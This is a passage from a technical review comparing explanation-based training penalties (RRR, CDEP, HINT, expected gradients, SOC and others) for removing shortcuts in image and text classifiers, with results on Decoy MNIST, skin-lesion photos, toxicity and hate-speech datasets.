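Selvaraju and colleagues also tried training the model's internal attention weights to match people's. This did little to reduce the reliance on question wording, because the later layers could still produce an answer without using the attended regions. The answer's gradients pass through those later layers, so a loss on the gradients constrains the whole path from region to answer. HINT raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on a test set where the usual answers to each type of question differ from those in training, even though the shortcut was in the words of the question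 and the HINT loss acts only on image regions.

Friedrich and colleagues use a different loss under the name HINT in their comparison. It omits the original's ranking and minimizes the squared difference between a normalized Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant pixels. Its odd results on the clothing images are therefore weak evidence about the original method.

### Expected gradients: averaging over baselines

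Expected gradients address *saturation*, where a feature has already had its full effect and a small change to it no longer affects the output. Suppose a model's output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output.

An older method, integrated gradients, handles this by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies the average by x − x′. With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. In general, the attributions add up to the model's output at x minus its output at x′.

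The choice of baseline causes trouble, however. With a black image as the baseline, the distance is zero for every black pixel, so black pixels can never get any attribution. Erion and colleagues therefore average over baselines drawn from the training data D:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

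Computing this accurately for each image would take hundreds of gradients, but Erion and colleagues found that one per image is enough during training. Each step uses one random training example as the baseline and one random point on the line, and the errors average out over many steps.

This shortcut changes the penalty slightly if the loss squares the attributions. In the example with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, a single sample gives 2 half of the time and 0 otherwise. The average is 1, which is the correct value, but the average of the squares is 2. So the loss also penalizes attributions that vary along the line, including ones that would cancel out on average. This is probably desirable for a masked feature, because the output should not depend on it anywhere.

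Erion and colleagues mostly used expected gradients for penalties that need no masks, such as one that makes neighbouring pixels have similar attributions. Rieger and colleagues penalized expected gradients in masked squares on Decoy MNIST, which worked about as well as RRR and CDEP.

The two groups disagree about the speed and memory use of expected gradients. Rieger and colleagues reported that the method was too slow and used too much memory to run on the skin-lesion images. Erion and colleagues then ran the same task using Rieger's published code, but trained the whole VGG16 network. They found that expected gradients were about as fast as RRR, and that both were faster than CDEP and used less memory. They attribute CDEP's reported advantage to the frozen layers and stored decompositions, and suspect that Rieger's group drew too many baselines per step. They accept that CDEP is probably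 more efficient when there are few feature groups, most of the network is frozen, and decomposition rules exist for its layers. Each group was comparing its own method with a rival's, but Friedrich and colleagues, who had proposed neither, also found that CDEP needed the most graphics memory of the methods they tested.

### The methods side by side

The last two columns give training time on Decoy MNIST as a multiple of ordinary training time. RRR is faster than CDEP in one set of timings and slower in the other, so small differences between methods probably depend on the implementation. The HINT timing is for the Grad-CAM version.

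| Method | Explanation in the loss | Direction | Model restrictions | Time, Friedrich and colleagues | Time, Rieger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | Input gradient | Penalizes masked features | Differentiable | 5.1× | 2.4× |
| CDEP | Contribution of a feature group | Moves it to a target, usually zero | Needs a rule for each layer type | 4.7× | 3.6× |
| RRR-G | Gradient or Grad-CAM map at the last convolutional layer | Penalizes masked regions | Convolutional | 3.0× | – |
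| RBR | Input gradient times simplified influence | Penalizes masked features | Differentiable; prone to unstable training | 10.5× | – |
| HINT | Gradient for each region, or Grad-CAM map | Rewards relevant regions | Differentiable, with region features; convolutional for Grad-CAM | 3.0× | – |
| Expected gradients | Gradient averaged between the input and random baselines | Penalizes masked features, or any other function of the attributions | Differentiable | – | 3.8× |

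## How the penalties compare on image benchmarks

When the shortcut is a small square that a mask covers exactly, almost all of the penalties remove most of its effect. On harder images, the published rankings of the penalties conflict, often because the research groups built their datasets, trained their networks and chose λ differently.

### Squares in the corner

Rieger and colleagues compared three penalties on Decoy MNIST, where a grey square reveals the digit in training but not in testing. Without a penalty, their network scored 60.1%. RRR raised this to 99.0%, expected gradients to 97.8% and CDEP to 97.2%. These are averages over thirty runs, so RRR's small lead over CDEP is probably real, but all three penalties essentially solved the problem.

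Friedrich and colleagues tested more methods on both the digits and the clothing version, which uses pictures from Fashion-MNIST. The table gives accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Training | Digits, test | Clothing, training | Clothing, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no squares in the data | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.1% |
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 99.5% | 58.3% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 98.7% | 89.4% |
| Extra training images | 98.9% | 99.1% | 87.7% |
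| RBR | 99.1% | 96.6% | 87.6% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 89.8% | 76.7% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 99.0% | 58.2% |

The methods performed almost equally well on the digit images but differed on the clothing images. On clothing, RRR matched the accuracy of a network trained on images without the squares, while RRR-G and CDEP recovered only about two thirds of the lost accuracy.

RRR-G and CDEP also fell to about 90% on the *training* images, so their penalties were suppressing useful evidence as well as the squares. RRR-G probably did this because its map is coarse. If the network's pooling layers halve the resolution, as is usual, each cell in its last convolutional layer depends on a window of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. Penalizing the corner cell therefore discourages the network from using much of a shirt or a boot. Digits leave the corners mostly empty, so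 the same penalty reduces accuracy less on digit images.

The results also depend on λ. Friedrich and colleagues picked each method's λ by its accuracy on the test set, so the methods in the table are better tuned than they would be in practice. For CDEP the best value was 1,000,000, the largest they tried, so a larger one might have done better. For HINT it was 1,000 on the digits but 0.1 on the clothing, where the result was no better than ordinary training. RRR was the least sensitive to λ, which is an advantage when there is no clean data for tuning.

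### One name for several tasks

Friedrich's and Rieger's groups added the same kind of squares to the same digit images and used almost identical convolutional networks. Without a penalty, Friedrich's network scored 78.9% and Rieger's scored 60.1%, a gap ten times as large as the differences between penalties in either study. The groups used different batch sizes and weight decay, and either might explain the gap.

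Other papers use the name Decoy MNIST for tasks that differ much more. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) puts a square in all four corners, so the clue is always in the same place. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) puts a digit beside a coloured decoy of equal size and swaps their sides at random. In its test images, the decoy always indicates a wrong digit, whereas the random shades in Ross's version indicate the right one about one time in ten.

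| Paper | Decoy | Network | Ordinary | RRR | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | Square in one random corner | Fully connected, two hidden layers | 55% | about 96% | – |
| Rieger and colleagues | Square in one random corner | Convolutional | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% |
| *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* | Squares in all four corners | Bayesian convolutional | 72.5% | – | – |
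| Friedrich and colleagues | Square in one random corner | Convolutional | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% |
| Heo and colleagues | Half of the image, on a random side | Fully connected, three layers | 15.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | Small patch in a random corner | Fully connected, one hidden layer | 63.9% | 92.2% | – |

A score on "Decoy MNIST" means little without knowing the version of the dataset and the baseline. The most striking example is CDEP, which almost solved the task in two studies but did not help in the study by Heo and colleagues. They think the difference arose because they used a different dataset. That is plausible, but they also used a different kind of network, so we can't tell which change made CDEP fail.

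RRR did much better than CDEP on Heo's version but still misclassified more than a quarter of the images. The size of the decoy probably contributed to these errors, since the same reliance on a decoy incurs a smaller penalty when spread over more pixels. Heo and colleagues found that RRR had made the network less sensitive to the digit as well as to the decoy. Their figures are averages over the ten digits, and on the worst digit RRR scored only 46.2%.

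### When the shortcut covers the evidence

In ColorMNIST, a dataset from Rieger and colleagues, each class of digit has its own colour, which a model can use as a shortcut. The colour is on the strokes of the digit, so the shortcut and the core feature occupy the same pixels and no mask can isolate the shortcut. The test images have inverted colours.

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.2% |
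| RRR | 0.2% |
| Expected gradients | 10.0% |
| CDEP | 31.0% |

Random guessing would score 10%. The ordinary network did far worse because the inverted colours misled it. The network trained with expected gradients reached 10% only when the penalty was strong enough to make it predict the same class for every image, so its score isn't a partial success.

CDEP did better on ColorMNIST because it can penalize single pixels without penalizing groups of them. A network that fully satisfied an RRR penalty on the digit's pixels would have to ignore the digit. The result therefore shows that CDEP can express a constraint that RRR cannot, but not that CDEP enforces constraints better in general.

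Even so, CDEP's network misclassified more than two thirds of the test images. Rieger and colleagues point out that converting the images to a single colour channel would solve this toy problem easily. A simple fix like this is worth looking for before training with any penalty.

### Skin lesions with coloured patches

The shortcut in the ISIC photographs is a coloured patch that appears on about half of the benign images and none of the 2,282 malignant ones. It was already in the data, which makes this test closer to a practical problem. Rieger and colleagues trained a VGG16 network, pretrained on ImageNet, to tell the two classes apart. They froze its early layers and averaged the results over three runs.

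| Training | AUC, images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |

Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalizing gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. But in this experiment, memory limits restricted RRR to batches of 16 images and a narrow search for settings, and its learning rate was a thousandth of the 0.01 they give for this task. They don't report results for an ordinary network trained with the same settings, so RRR may have scored low because these settings kept the network from learning enough.

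Friedrich and colleagues' results support that explanation. They also trained VGG16 on ISIC in batches of 16, but with a different optimizer and a learning rate of 0.001. RRR reached 88.1% accuracy on images without patches, compared with 88.4% for ordinary training, so the small batch size alone does not make RRR fail.

CDEP's advantage is also small, at 0.02 over ordinary training and 0.01 over the network trained without patched images. Leaving those images out requires knowing which ones have patches, but it needs no mask, penalty or λ. It works here because thousands of benign images remain, but if every benign image had a patch, none would be left to train on.

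The benchmark also leaves little room for improvement. The patch identifies only half of the benign images, so even a network that relies on it must learn from the lesions to tell the other half from cancers.

AUC on images without patches is also a poor measure of reliance on the patch. Suppose a network's score for cancer is the sum of a lesion term and a patch term:

$$s(x) = s_{\text{lesion}}(x) + s_{\text{patch}}(x)$$

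When no image has a patch, the second term is the same for every image, so it cannot change their order, and AUC depends only on order. A network could therefore rely heavily on patches and still have an excellent AUC on these images. Real networks may not simply add the two terms, but the example shows that this AUC mainly measures how well the network has learned about lesions.

The AUC on all test images has a different problem. The network trained without any patched images also reached 0.93, although it could not have learned that patches go with benign lesions. Patched images may be easier to classify, and Heo and colleagues suggest that this is because those images show lesions at a smaller scale.

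### A gain that may be a change of threshold

Reliance on the patch should affect accuracy, because a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of cancer will call too many patch-free images malignant. Heo and colleagues measured accuracy separately for each group, using a network smaller than VGG16 and trained from scratch.

| Group | Ordinary | RRR | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 55.9% | 67.1% | 72.1% |
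| Benign, with patch | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| Malignant | 79.6% | 63.2% | 62.2% |

Both penalties improved accuracy on benign lesions without patches, as removing the shortcut should. But they also raised the share of cancers the network missed from about 20% to 37% or 38%. Average accuracy across the two groups without patches, benign lesions and cancers, was 67.8% for ordinary training, 65.2% for RRR and 67.2% for CDEP, so neither penalty made the network better at telling those lesions apart. Raising the ordinary network's threshold for reporting cancer might have had much the same effect.

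Ghitu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with another small network. RRR raised worst-group accuracy from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy across the groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. A better worst-group score on ISIC therefore does not prove that a model is better at detecting cancer, and in screening, the extra missed cancers could easily outweigh the gain.

None of the six methods that Friedrich and colleagues tested improved accuracy on patch-free ISIC images, although some moved the networks' explanations away from the patches. RRR-G matched ordinary training at 88.4%, RRR, CDEP, HINT and the extra training images came within a point of that, and RBR fell to 80.3%. About 81% of the collection's patch-free photographs are benign, so a classifier that never reports cancer would do about as well as RBR.

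Friedrich and colleagues also scored the networks on a test set whose benign images all had patches. Ordinary training reached 93.0% there, and they take the higher figure as a sign that the networks still used the patches. They may be right, but results from Rieger's network, which was trained without patched images, suggest that such images are easier to classify anyway. One could distinguish the two explanations by adding a patch to images of malignant lesions and recording how often the prediction changes.

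### Repairing a network that already uses the shortcut

People often discover a shortcut after training. Friedrich and colleagues trained models on the decoy images for 50 epochs in the ordinary way before switching on RRR or one of the other corrections. They report that the models recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR.

They suspect that RBR needed more tuning, and the same may be true of CDEP. The paper lists one λ per method and dataset for all its experiments, and that λ was chosen for training from scratch. A λ chosen this way can be far too strong for a network that already relies on the squares. The failures suggest that reusing λ is risky, but they don't show that CDEP or RBR can't repair a trained network.

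Rieger's success with CDEP on ISIC is not a counterexample, because the network, though pretrained on ImageNet, had not yet learned to associate patches with benign lesions when CDEP training began.

*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* corrected a network after one epoch of ordinary training, using 189 annotated images. Accuracy came within 1.7 percentage points of the 98.7% that the network reached on plain digits, but a network has little time to learn a shortcut in one epoch. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) used RRR as a baseline for correcting three fully trained networks, including VGG-16. It searched for λ between 0.00005 and 10 million, so a failed repair after testing only a few values of λ is weak evidence against a method.

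### Larger pretrained networks and transformers

Most of these comparisons used small networks, and results on larger ones are less encouraging. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on six classes of Salient ImageNet. RRR raised relative core sensitivity from 47.9 to 52.5 but lowered accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. Ghitu and colleagues found a similarly small gain, also with a loss of accuracy. The two papers share two authors and much of their method, so their results are only partly independent.

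Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested penalties on a wider range of shortcuts. They put Fashion-MNIST clothing on photographic backgrounds and gave the images one of three clues to their labels: a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. The clue was right for 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned ViT-B/16, a pretrained vision transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

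Of their two input-gradient penalties, one grew with the share of the gradient that fell outside the clothing, and the other rewarded a close match between the gradient map and the clothing's outline. On test images with random clues, neither raised accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points on average. Training on extra copies of the images that showed only the clothing raised it by up to 4.8 points. The transformer was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve, but the pattern was the same.

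These gains are tiny compared with the 20 to 40 points that RRR recovered on Decoy MNIST. Several differences in the task help to explain this:

- At least 5% of the training images contradicted the clue, and often many more did, so ordinary training already had some reason to learn the clothing.
- The averages include settings where the clue was weak and there was little to correct. The clearest gains came where it was strong.
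- The mask covered everything outside the clothing, and it could not separate a tint from the clothing itself.

Dembinsky and colleagues also used a different loss from RRR's. RRR penalizes the size of the masked gradients, which has no upper limit. Dembinsky and colleagues rescaled each gradient map to a fixed total, so their penalty on the outside share could never exceed λ, and they tried no λ above 1. In some runs, especially with the transformer, this penalty was a hundredth the size of the prediction loss, well outside the range Ross and colleagues recommend. Dembinsky and colleagues found that raising λ further within the range they tried had little effect, but they did not test RRR's own loss. Their results are good evidence that success on Decoy MNIST doesn't carry over automatically, but weaker evidence about how a well-tuned RRR would perform on the same images.

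### Which rankings hold across studies

The most consistent result is that RRR does at least as well as CDEP when a mask separates the shortcut from the evidence. RRR scored higher on all three versions of Decoy MNIST where researchers tested both, and on the decoy clothing. It also scored higher when Heo and colleagues tested both on sugar beet leaves, with the background of the test images replaced by a constant colour. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 68.2% with RRR, 54.2% with CDEP and 54.8% with ordinary training. RRR's lead varies widely, from under 2 points on Rieger's digits to 58 on Heo's.

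Several of these results are easier to trust because they go against the interests of the people who reported them. Rieger and colleagues introduced CDEP, but RRR scored slightly higher in their own Decoy MNIST test. Members of Friedrich's team had helped develop RRR-G and RBR, but RRR did best in the team's test on clothing images.

CDEP's large lead over RRR on ISIC did not recur. In Friedrich's study, the two were within 0.2 points of each other on patch-free images, and in Heo's they were within a point on worst-group accuracy. The way CDEP works clearly explains CDEP's lead on ColorMNIST, but the evidence for that lead is one toy dataset from the group that proposed the method.

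The rankings of RRR-G (below RRR but far above ordinary training), RBR and HINT come from Friedrich's study alone. All three rankings depend on small images and on λ values chosen using the test set. On a large photograph, each cell of the Grad-CAM map may cover a much smaller share of the image, so RRR-G's disadvantage could shrink or disappear.

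## Text classifiers: rationales and identity terms

Text classifiers have input gradients even though a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't change by a small amount. This is possible because the network first looks up a list of numbers for each word, its *embedding*, and the output changes smoothly with those numbers. Each word therefore has a vector of derivatives, often more than a hundred of them, which a penalty has to reduce to one score.

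### From a vector to a word's score

Let e_i be the embedding of word i, and let g_i be the gradient of the output with respect to it. RRR's squared gradient would give the first score below. Several text studies use the second, *input × gradient*, which multiplies each derivative by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results:

$$\lVert g_i\rVert^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad g_i\cdot e_i$$

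One score can be large when the other is zero. Suppose embeddings have two entries, the output is twice their sum, and the word's embedding is (1, −1). The first score is 2² + 2² = 8 and the second is 2 − 2 = 0. Deleting the word, by setting its embedding to zeros, leaves the output at 0, so the second score correctly predicts the effect of deletion. But swapping in a word with the embedding (1, 1) raises the output from 0 to 4, which the second score doesn't reflect. The swap is the relevant comparison for checking whether a classifier treats "I am gay" differently from "I am straight".

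In a real network, neither score reliably predicts the effect of deleting a word, because a gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes. Integrated gradients do better because they accumulate gradients along the whole path from a baseline to the word's embedding. Occlusion removes the word and measures how much the output changes.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

Classifiers for detecting abusive comments often treat words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim", as signs of abuse, because those words are common in abusive training examples. In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, 9.7% of them toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic, compared with 8.5% for "I am straight".

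The penalty uses integrated gradients. A word's attribution a_i is the sum of the attributions of its embedding's entries, and the loss adds λa_i² for every word on a list of identity terms and nothing for other words. After training with the penalty, the two sentences scored 14.1% and 14.4%.

Liu and Avci compared the penalty with two simpler remedies: giving more weight to training comments that mention identity terms, and replacing all the terms with one special token. They tested on real comments and on template sentences such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___". F1 falls both when a classifier misses abuse and when it flags harmless text. The false-positive gap is the sum, over all the terms, of the difference between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

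| Training | F1, all comments | F1, comments with identity terms | AUC, templates | False-positive gap, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.728 | 0.692 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| More weight on identity-term comments | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| Terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.528 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty | 0.752 | 0.697 | 0.952 | 0.01 |

Replacement automatically reduces the gap to zero, since sentences that differ only in which listed term they use become identical. On real comments containing identity terms, replacement and the penalty each reduced false positives from 1.1% of comments to 0.8%. But replacement raised the share of missed abuse from 5.7% to 8.1%, while the penalty raised it only to 5.8%. A replaced term gives the network no information, whereas a penalized term can still affect how the network processes the surrounding words.

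The penalty slowed training from 1 minute to 30 minutes with 50 gradients per path, or to 6 minutes with 10. Training normally and then adding the penalty for two epochs was faster. This reduced the gap to 0.00, with an F1 of 0.720 on all comments, so the method can repair a text classifier that has already learned the association.

Liu and Avci acknowledge that a network trained to give identity terms no weight may miss cases where people use those terms as insults.

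Liu and Avci also used their loss to raise attributions, giving known toxic words a target of 1. This helped a lot when the network had only 1% or 5% of the training data, and the benefit shrank as the data grew. But on the smallest training sets, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than the network did with or without these targets.

### Penalizing the effect of removing a word

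Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, applied a similar penalty to BERT, a pretrained language model with about 110 million parameters. Let s(x) be the logit for "hate" minus the logit for "not hate", and let x∖w be the text with word w blanked out. The importance of the word, and the penalty for a text, are

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\big], \qquad \alpha\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{list}}\phi(w)^2$$

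Kennedy and colleagues measured a word's effect by comparing the classifier's outputs with and without it, so they didn't need RRR's second differentiation. They tried plain occlusion, which uses only the original text, and sampling and occlusion (SOC), which averages the difference over versions of the surrounding words generated by a language model.

The averaging changes which uses of a word the penalty discourages. Suppose "Muslim" raises the score by 2 in half of the generated contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. These effects average to 0, so SOC does not penalize the network for using the word in combination with other words. Plain occlusion measures the effect in a single text, so it penalizes the change of 2 in either case.

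Kennedy and colleagues trained classifiers on posts from two sites with a lot of hate speech, Gab (24,353 posts, 2,027 of them hateful) and the white supremacist forum Stormfront (7,896 sentences, 1,059 of them hateful). To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing at least one of 25 identity terms, and assumed that none were hateful. For Stormfront, they used 10 of the terms and 5,000 articles. The results are averages over ten runs.

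| Training | Gab, F1 | Gab model, news articles flagged | Stormfront, F1 | Stormfront model, news articles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% | 55.4 | 7.7% |
| Identity terms deleted | 63.4 | 10.2% | 54.6 | 7.5% |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 10.6% | 53.8 | 4.6% |
| SOC, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% | 55.6 | 6.1% |
| SOC, α = 1 | 66.7 | 9.9% | 55.0 | 4.6% |

On Gab, the stronger SOC penalty reduced false positives as much as deleting identity terms did, and it lowered F1 less. Most of the F1 difference came from recall: the SOC network detected 69.4% of the hateful posts, and the network without identity terms detected 60.1%. Plain occlusion lowered F1 more than SOC did at a similar false-positive rate, as one would expect if it also suppresses useful combinations. On Stormfront, where BERT already produced fewer false positives, deletion hardly helped. False-positive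 rates on Gab varied between runs by 3 to 5 points, so the smaller differences in the table are unreliable.

### Regularizing attention without a word list

The effect of a penalty on listed words depends on which words are listed. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* by using Kennedy's SOC method to train a classifier to detect misogyny in English tweets, first with the method's list of 24 terms and then with "woman" and "women" removed from the list.

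Their own method needs no list. BERT is a *transformer*: each layer builds a new vector for every word as a weighted average of information from all the words. The weights in that average are the *attention weights*. If word i gives weight a_ij to word j, its attention entropy is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij}\log a_{ij}$$

In a ten-word text, equal weights give an entropy of 2.3, and putting all the weight on one word gives 0. The loss rewards high entropy in every layer, so that each vector draws on more of the sentence and no single word dominates. (Attanasio and colleagues apply a softmax to the weights first, which compresses the range for ten words to between 2.23 and 2.30.)

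The table gives the AUC within template sentences about each identity term, averaged over the terms, and the weighted F1 on ordinary test tweets.

| Training | AUC, templates | F1, real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 71.0 | 69.6 |
| SOC, full list | 78.1 | 57.4 |
| SOC, "woman" and "women" missing | 68.6 | 51.1 |
| Attention entropy | 80.1 | 70.9 |

With two words missing from the list, the SOC penalty did worse than no penalty. Even with the full list, its F1 was poor, which contradicts Kennedy's results, where the penalty lowered F1 only slightly. The data were different, and Attanasio and colleagues found that SOC's results varied a lot between runs, so their version may have needed more tuning.

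In Italian, the entropy method raised the AUC on templates only from 47.3 to 48.6, still below the 50 of random guessing. The method does not specify which words are irrelevant, so it resembles a gradient penalty with no mask. It discourages narrow attention to slurs as much as to "woman", and it cannot forbid a particular shortcut. But the words with the lowest entropy in an ordinarily trained model can suggest candidates for a list of irrelevant words. On the English tweets, these included "girls", several insults, and unremarkable words like "trying".

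### Matching the words that annotators marked

Identity-term lists specify words a classifier should ignore, while rationale supervision uses words that annotators marked as evidence to show what it should rely on. Zaidan's 2007 work did this with film reviews. The explanation loss measures how far the model's word scores are from the human marks, which are 1 for marked words and 0 for all others. It can be the mean absolute difference or a looser measure such as the *order loss*, which only requires every marked word to score higher than every unmarked one.

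In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested 18 combinations of score and mismatch on BigBird, a transformer built for long texts. They trained it on short film reviews (SST) and tested it on reviews from other sources. For a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, they trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI. The table gives accuracy for reviews and F1 for sentence pairs, averaged over three runs.

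| Training | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input × gradient, absolute difference | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Last-layer attention, absolute difference | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
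| Learned scores, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 86.4 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

Accuracy on SST barely changed. On new sources, the best combinations gained several points and the worst lost up to 15, so testing only on the original source would have missed both effects. The order loss was the best input × gradient loss for sentence pairs and the worst for reviews.

Three runs are too few for such unstable results. On the long film reviews, the standard deviation without rationales was 6.8 points, larger than the gains. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained the same kind of model on the same task 15 times, using the absolute difference. The average F1 on long reviews was 91.0 without rationales, 91.1 with input × gradient and 93.1 with attention. The gain for input × gradient was therefore 0.1 points, compared with Joshi's 5.7.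 Part of attention's 2.1-point gain came from fewer runs generalizing very badly.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the models on *contrast sets*, in which people had edited film reviews slightly to change their meaning. A model passes an item only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly. Input × gradient with the absolute difference raised the pass rate from 73.9% to 81.5%. Replacing the rationales with two general dictionaries of emotional words raised it to 83.5%, so a ready-made list may be an adequate substitute for marking every review. The dictionaries did less well on artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as handling negation.

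The evidence on how many rationales are needed is less clear. Accuracy on the long reviews was 92.4% with rationales for a random 5% of the training reviews, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. Choosing the 5% where an ordinary model's word scores were lowest gave 96.5%. Extra correct rationales should not reduce accuracy, so much of this variation is probably noise.

Joshi and colleagues found that annotators took 141 seconds to label a review, 110 seconds to mark the rationale when the label was already known, and 263 seconds to do both. They conclude that 30 minutes of marking rationales helps about as much as 24 hours of labelling. But 30 minutes is only enough for 16 rationales, and the differences on contrast sets were well within the variation between runs. With 48 hours of annotation, labelling gave a pass rate of 77.1% and marking rationales gave 73.4%.

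Their hate-speech experiment shows how a badly chosen target can backfire. They gave identity terms a target of 0 and every other word a target of 1, then trained on Stormfront with input × gradient. Four of the five losses widened the false-positive gap between groups, from 1.11 to between 1.39 and 2.18. The fifth, the order loss, narrowed it to 0.56. The pattern was the same on Gab.

Joshi and colleagues attribute the order loss's advantage to its looser constraints. Their scaling may also matter, because they passed each score through a sigmoid, which turns a raw score of zero into 0.5. An identity term with no influence therefore still scores above its target of 0, and the loss keeps pushing its raw score below zero, which makes the word count against the correct label. The other losses also require words like "the" and "is" to be important. Liu and Avci avoided both problems by setting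 the target for the raw attribution to zero and applying no target to unlisted words.

### Whether guided models rely on the marked words

Ferreira and colleagues asked whether models trained on rationales really use the marked words more. A better match with the rationales under the attribution method used in training is weak evidence of this, as it was for Rao's Energy loss. If the model had changed which words it used, other attribution methods should show a change too.

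They guided BigBird with one of three methods:

- **Top-layer attention** uses the attention weights of the last layer alone.
- **Attention rollout** combines the weights of all the layers.
- **Input × gradient** also depends on the whole network.

They then measured each model with all three methods and with others they never used in training, including DecompX, which divides the network's output into a part for each word. The score is an AUC, on a scale from 0 to 100, for ranking marked words above unmarked ones.

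In the usual *joint* training, the researcher picks λ for good classification. Ferreira and colleagues also tried *constrained* training, which forces a close match by minimizing the classification loss subject to a limit b on the explanation loss:

$$\min_\theta L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

They set b close to the lowest explanation loss the network could reach when trained on that loss alone. The first four columns of results show agreement with the human marks on SST, and the last shows F1 on long film reviews.

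| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX | F1, long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 58.5 | 91.0 |
| Joint, attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 93.1 |
| Joint, rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 58.6 | 92.7 |
| Joint, input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 58.0 | 91.1 |
| Constrained, attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 57.6 | 90.6 |
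| Constrained, rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 89.6 |
| Constrained, input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 61.3 | 75.8 |

Joint training on attention more than doubled the agreement measured by top-layer attention but left the other three measures unchanged. A further method, ALTI, showed a modest rise from 59.0 to 64.5. The attention weights in the lower layers hardly changed. This is possible because, by the last layer, the vector at each word's position already contains information from the rest of the text. The last layer can put all its weight on "marvellous" and still receive whatever the lower layers have copied there from unmarked words.

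Joint training on rollout or input × gradient barely changed even the measure it targeted. Both measures depend on the whole network, so changing them requires changing how the network classifies. The λ that gave the best classification was too small to do that.

The rollout result fits poorly with the usual account of why rationales help. F1 on long reviews rose by 1.7 points even though no measure showed any real increase in reliance on the marked words. Something else, perhaps a general stabilizing effect on training, must have produced the gain.

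Constrained training on rollout increased reliance on the marked words, according to every measure. But performance fell on all the test sets, including SST itself, where F1 dropped from 94.4 to 91.1. With input × gradient, F1 on long reviews fell to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Across models, agreement with the marks did not predict F1 on new sources.

These experiments cover only one model and one task. Their constraint is severe because it requires a near-perfect match with marks that give every marked word the same importance, so a gentler one might do less harm. They also test rationales on data with no known shortcut, whereas Liu and Avci, and Kennedy and colleagues, were correcting a specific fault and checked the correction by changing the text or its source.

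### Planted cues in film reviews

Rieger and colleagues ran a direct test of this kind with CDEP. They added misleading words to the SST training reviews, trained an LSTM (an older kind of network that reads a text word by word), and tested it on reviews where those words no longer indicated the label.

| Planted cue | Ordinary training | CDEP |
|---|---|---|
| "text" in positive reviews, "video" in negative ones | 56.6% | 75.4% |
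| "the" in one class, "a" in the other | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" in positive reviews, "he" in negative ones | 64.2% | 78.0% |

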